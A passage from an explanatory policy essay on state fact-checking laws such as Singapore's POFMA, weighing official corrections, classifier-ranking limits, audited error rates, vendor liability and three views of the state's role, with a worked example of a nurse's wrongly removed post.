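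A speaker who refuses to comply risks much more. Singapore blocked the website of East Asia Forum, an academic publication, after it didn't carry a correction, MDDI announced. The activist Kokila Annamalai went on trial in October 2026 for defying a direction about posts on the death penalty, the first such trial, according to CNA's *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* (2026). Speakers who comply can still be prosecuted, because sharing a false statement can itself be a crime. Police charged the government critic Jay Ish'haq Rajoo over several TikTok videos in March, although he had posted the correction that a 2025 direction required.

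#### Whether corrections work

Goh found that orders came an average of 6.25 days after a post, though the most common interval was one day. By the sixth day, most people who will see a news post have seen it. Unlike deletion, sending the correction to everyone who saw the falsehood partly solves this problem. The same method could tell those readers if the correction turned out to be wrong.

It is less clear whether readers believe the notices. In a survey of about 2,000 people about the 2020 election, 39 percent were confident that rules like POFMA had reduced false information online, 20 percent disagreed, and the rest were neutral. The survey did not measure whether the law actually had this effect. Mistaken corrections do little harm if readers ignore them, but accurate corrections would then be of little use.

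### Limits on what the software may do

Another way to protect speakers is to let classifiers choose which posts human reviewers read first, and forbid anyone to act on the score alone. The EFF, an American digital rights group, recommended this for platforms in July 2026. It wants software to flag and prioritise posts, people to interpret them and decide appeals, and lawmakers to avoid requiring automated moderation. The group cites leaked documents saying that Meta's terrorism filters wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time", which presumably means 77 percent of the deletions were mistakes. Those filters are several years old.

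Under this rule, the operator pays for the reviewers and has a reason to buy more precise software, because each wrong flag wastes staff time. The Twitter audit supports using the software to flag content for reviewers. But hurried reviewers may approve whatever the software ranks highly, and if software now makes fewer mistakes than people on some kinds of content, the rule could add errors there as well as expense.

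Ranking also determines whose posts officials read. If the classifier ranks criticism of hospitals highly, officials will look at the nurse's account and ignore somebody else's, even though a careful reviewer will clear her.

Publishing audited error rates would help in every case by showing agencies, courts and voters how often the verdicts are wrong. An audit needn't cost much. By reinvestigating about 385 randomly chosen verdicts, an auditor could estimate the share that were wrong to within five percentage points, which would take about 24 working days at half an hour per verdict. The auditor would need sources outside the ministries, and would have to repeat the audit for each language and after each software update.

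A vendor could share the liability by promising in its contract to flag no more than one acceptable post in 1,000, and paying the agency, say, 100 rupees for each wrong flag above that. In the earlier example, the poor software wrongly flagged 49,850 posts out of a million and the limit would have been 997, so the vendor would owe almost 4.9 million rupees. It would soon improve the software or raise the threshold. But a vendor that pays only for wrong flags does best by flagging nothing, so the contract also has to penalise missed falsehoods, which are harder to count. Some of the money should also go to the people whose posts came down, because otherwise the agency profits from mistakes that harmed them.

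None of the governments in the earlier examples has published an audited error rate for a truth classifier or said that its vendor pays for wrong flags, and both measures remain untested proposals.

### Three views of the state's role

People who disagree about these proposals often disagree about something more basic, which is whether the state should rule on truth at all.

Some people think governments shouldn't decide whether posts are true. Justice Patel took roughly this position in the Bombay fact-check case, when he objected to anyone deciding such questions unilaterally. The strongest reason is that the state has a conflict of interest when a post criticises it. Courts would still decide whether a medicine seller had lied, because fraud and defamation are offences that a judge can try under established rules. The drawback is that some harmful falsehoods would break no law and stay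 up.

Others would let the state act on falsehoods if strong safeguards are in place first. An agency would have to persuade an independent judge, with the burden of proof on the state, before a post came down. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told Goh that putting safeguards up front would reduce the risk that some future government abuses its power. This would delay action, since even a fast court would probably need a day to rule on a rumour that spreads in an hour.

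Singapore's government favours letting the state or the platforms act at once and fix mistakes afterwards, as did the British police inspectorate after the Southport riots. Their case is strongest when harm is quick and irreversible and the first step is mild. When the news site MalaysiaNow refused to publish a correction that Singapore's MDDI had ordered, the ministry announced that it would block the site. In the same announcement, it defended the correction by saying that readers could compare both versions and judge for themselves.

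| Proposal | The state shouldn't rule on truth | Strong safeguards first | Act fast, correct later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court order before removal | Yes, if falsity alone is never a ground | Yes | Only after a temporary measure |
| State pays for wrong orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Platforms restore or pay | Divided, since it forces companies to carry speech | Yes | Yes, if state orders are exempt |
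| Refunded deposit | Yes, for platforms' own removals | Yes | Yes |
| Official corrections | Only as a voluntary reply | If an independent body rules first | Yes |
| Classifiers only rank posts | For platforms, but not for governments | Yes | When there is time |
| Audited error rates and vendor liability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three camps could support compensation and published error rates, but they disagree about what should happen to a post while nobody knows whether it is true. Two hours after the invented factory explosion, the first camp would leave the resident's post about a chemical leak alone. People who want safeguards first would leave it up unless a judge intervened, and those who favour speed would label or remove it.

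Evidence could change some people's minds. If an audit showed that half of an agency's early verdicts were wrong, acting quickly would be much harder to defend. If it showed that one in 100 was wrong, prior court approval would seem less necessary. Neither result would persuade someone who objects to a government judging its own critics, because that conflict of interest remains however accurate the software becomes.

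### The nurse's post under two proposals

An example makes the difference between the proposals easier to see. Suppose ten families will each waste 1,000 rupees on a trip to the dialysis ward unless they learn from the nurse's post that the machines are not running. Nine of them would see the post in its first 30 hours if it stayed up. An official wrongly orders its removal as soon as it appears, and the platform complies. If nothing else happens, the families lose 10,000 rupees in total, while the platform and the agency pay nothing.

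Under a refundable deposit scheme, the nurse pays 500 rupees to an outside body, which decides in her favour after three days. The platform restores the post, but nine families have already made the journey. The platform pays the nurse 800 rupees and the body 1,000, a total of 1,800 rupees for the official's mistake, and the agency pays nothing.

Under a correction rule, the official leaves the nurse's photograph up but orders a notice beside it saying that the machines are working. If half the families believe the notice, five make the journey and lose 5,000 rupees. The notice is also a public statement that the nurse spread a falsehood, and she can go to court at her own expense to have it withdrawn.

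| Who pays, in rupees | Removal today | Refundable deposit | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten families | 10,000 | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Nurse | Her post | An evening's work, less a gain of 300 | Her reputation, and court fees if she appeals |
| Platform | 0 | 1,800 | Almost nothing |
| Agency | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correction is better for the families unless more than nine in ten of them believe the notice. The deposit is better for the nurse because it clears her name, but only if she appeals, and only a minority do. Neither remedy gives the official a reason to phone the ward. If the agency had to refund the deposit and pay the families' 9,000 rupees itself, a call that cost 500 rupees of an official's time would pay for itself even if only one call in 18 caught such a mistake.
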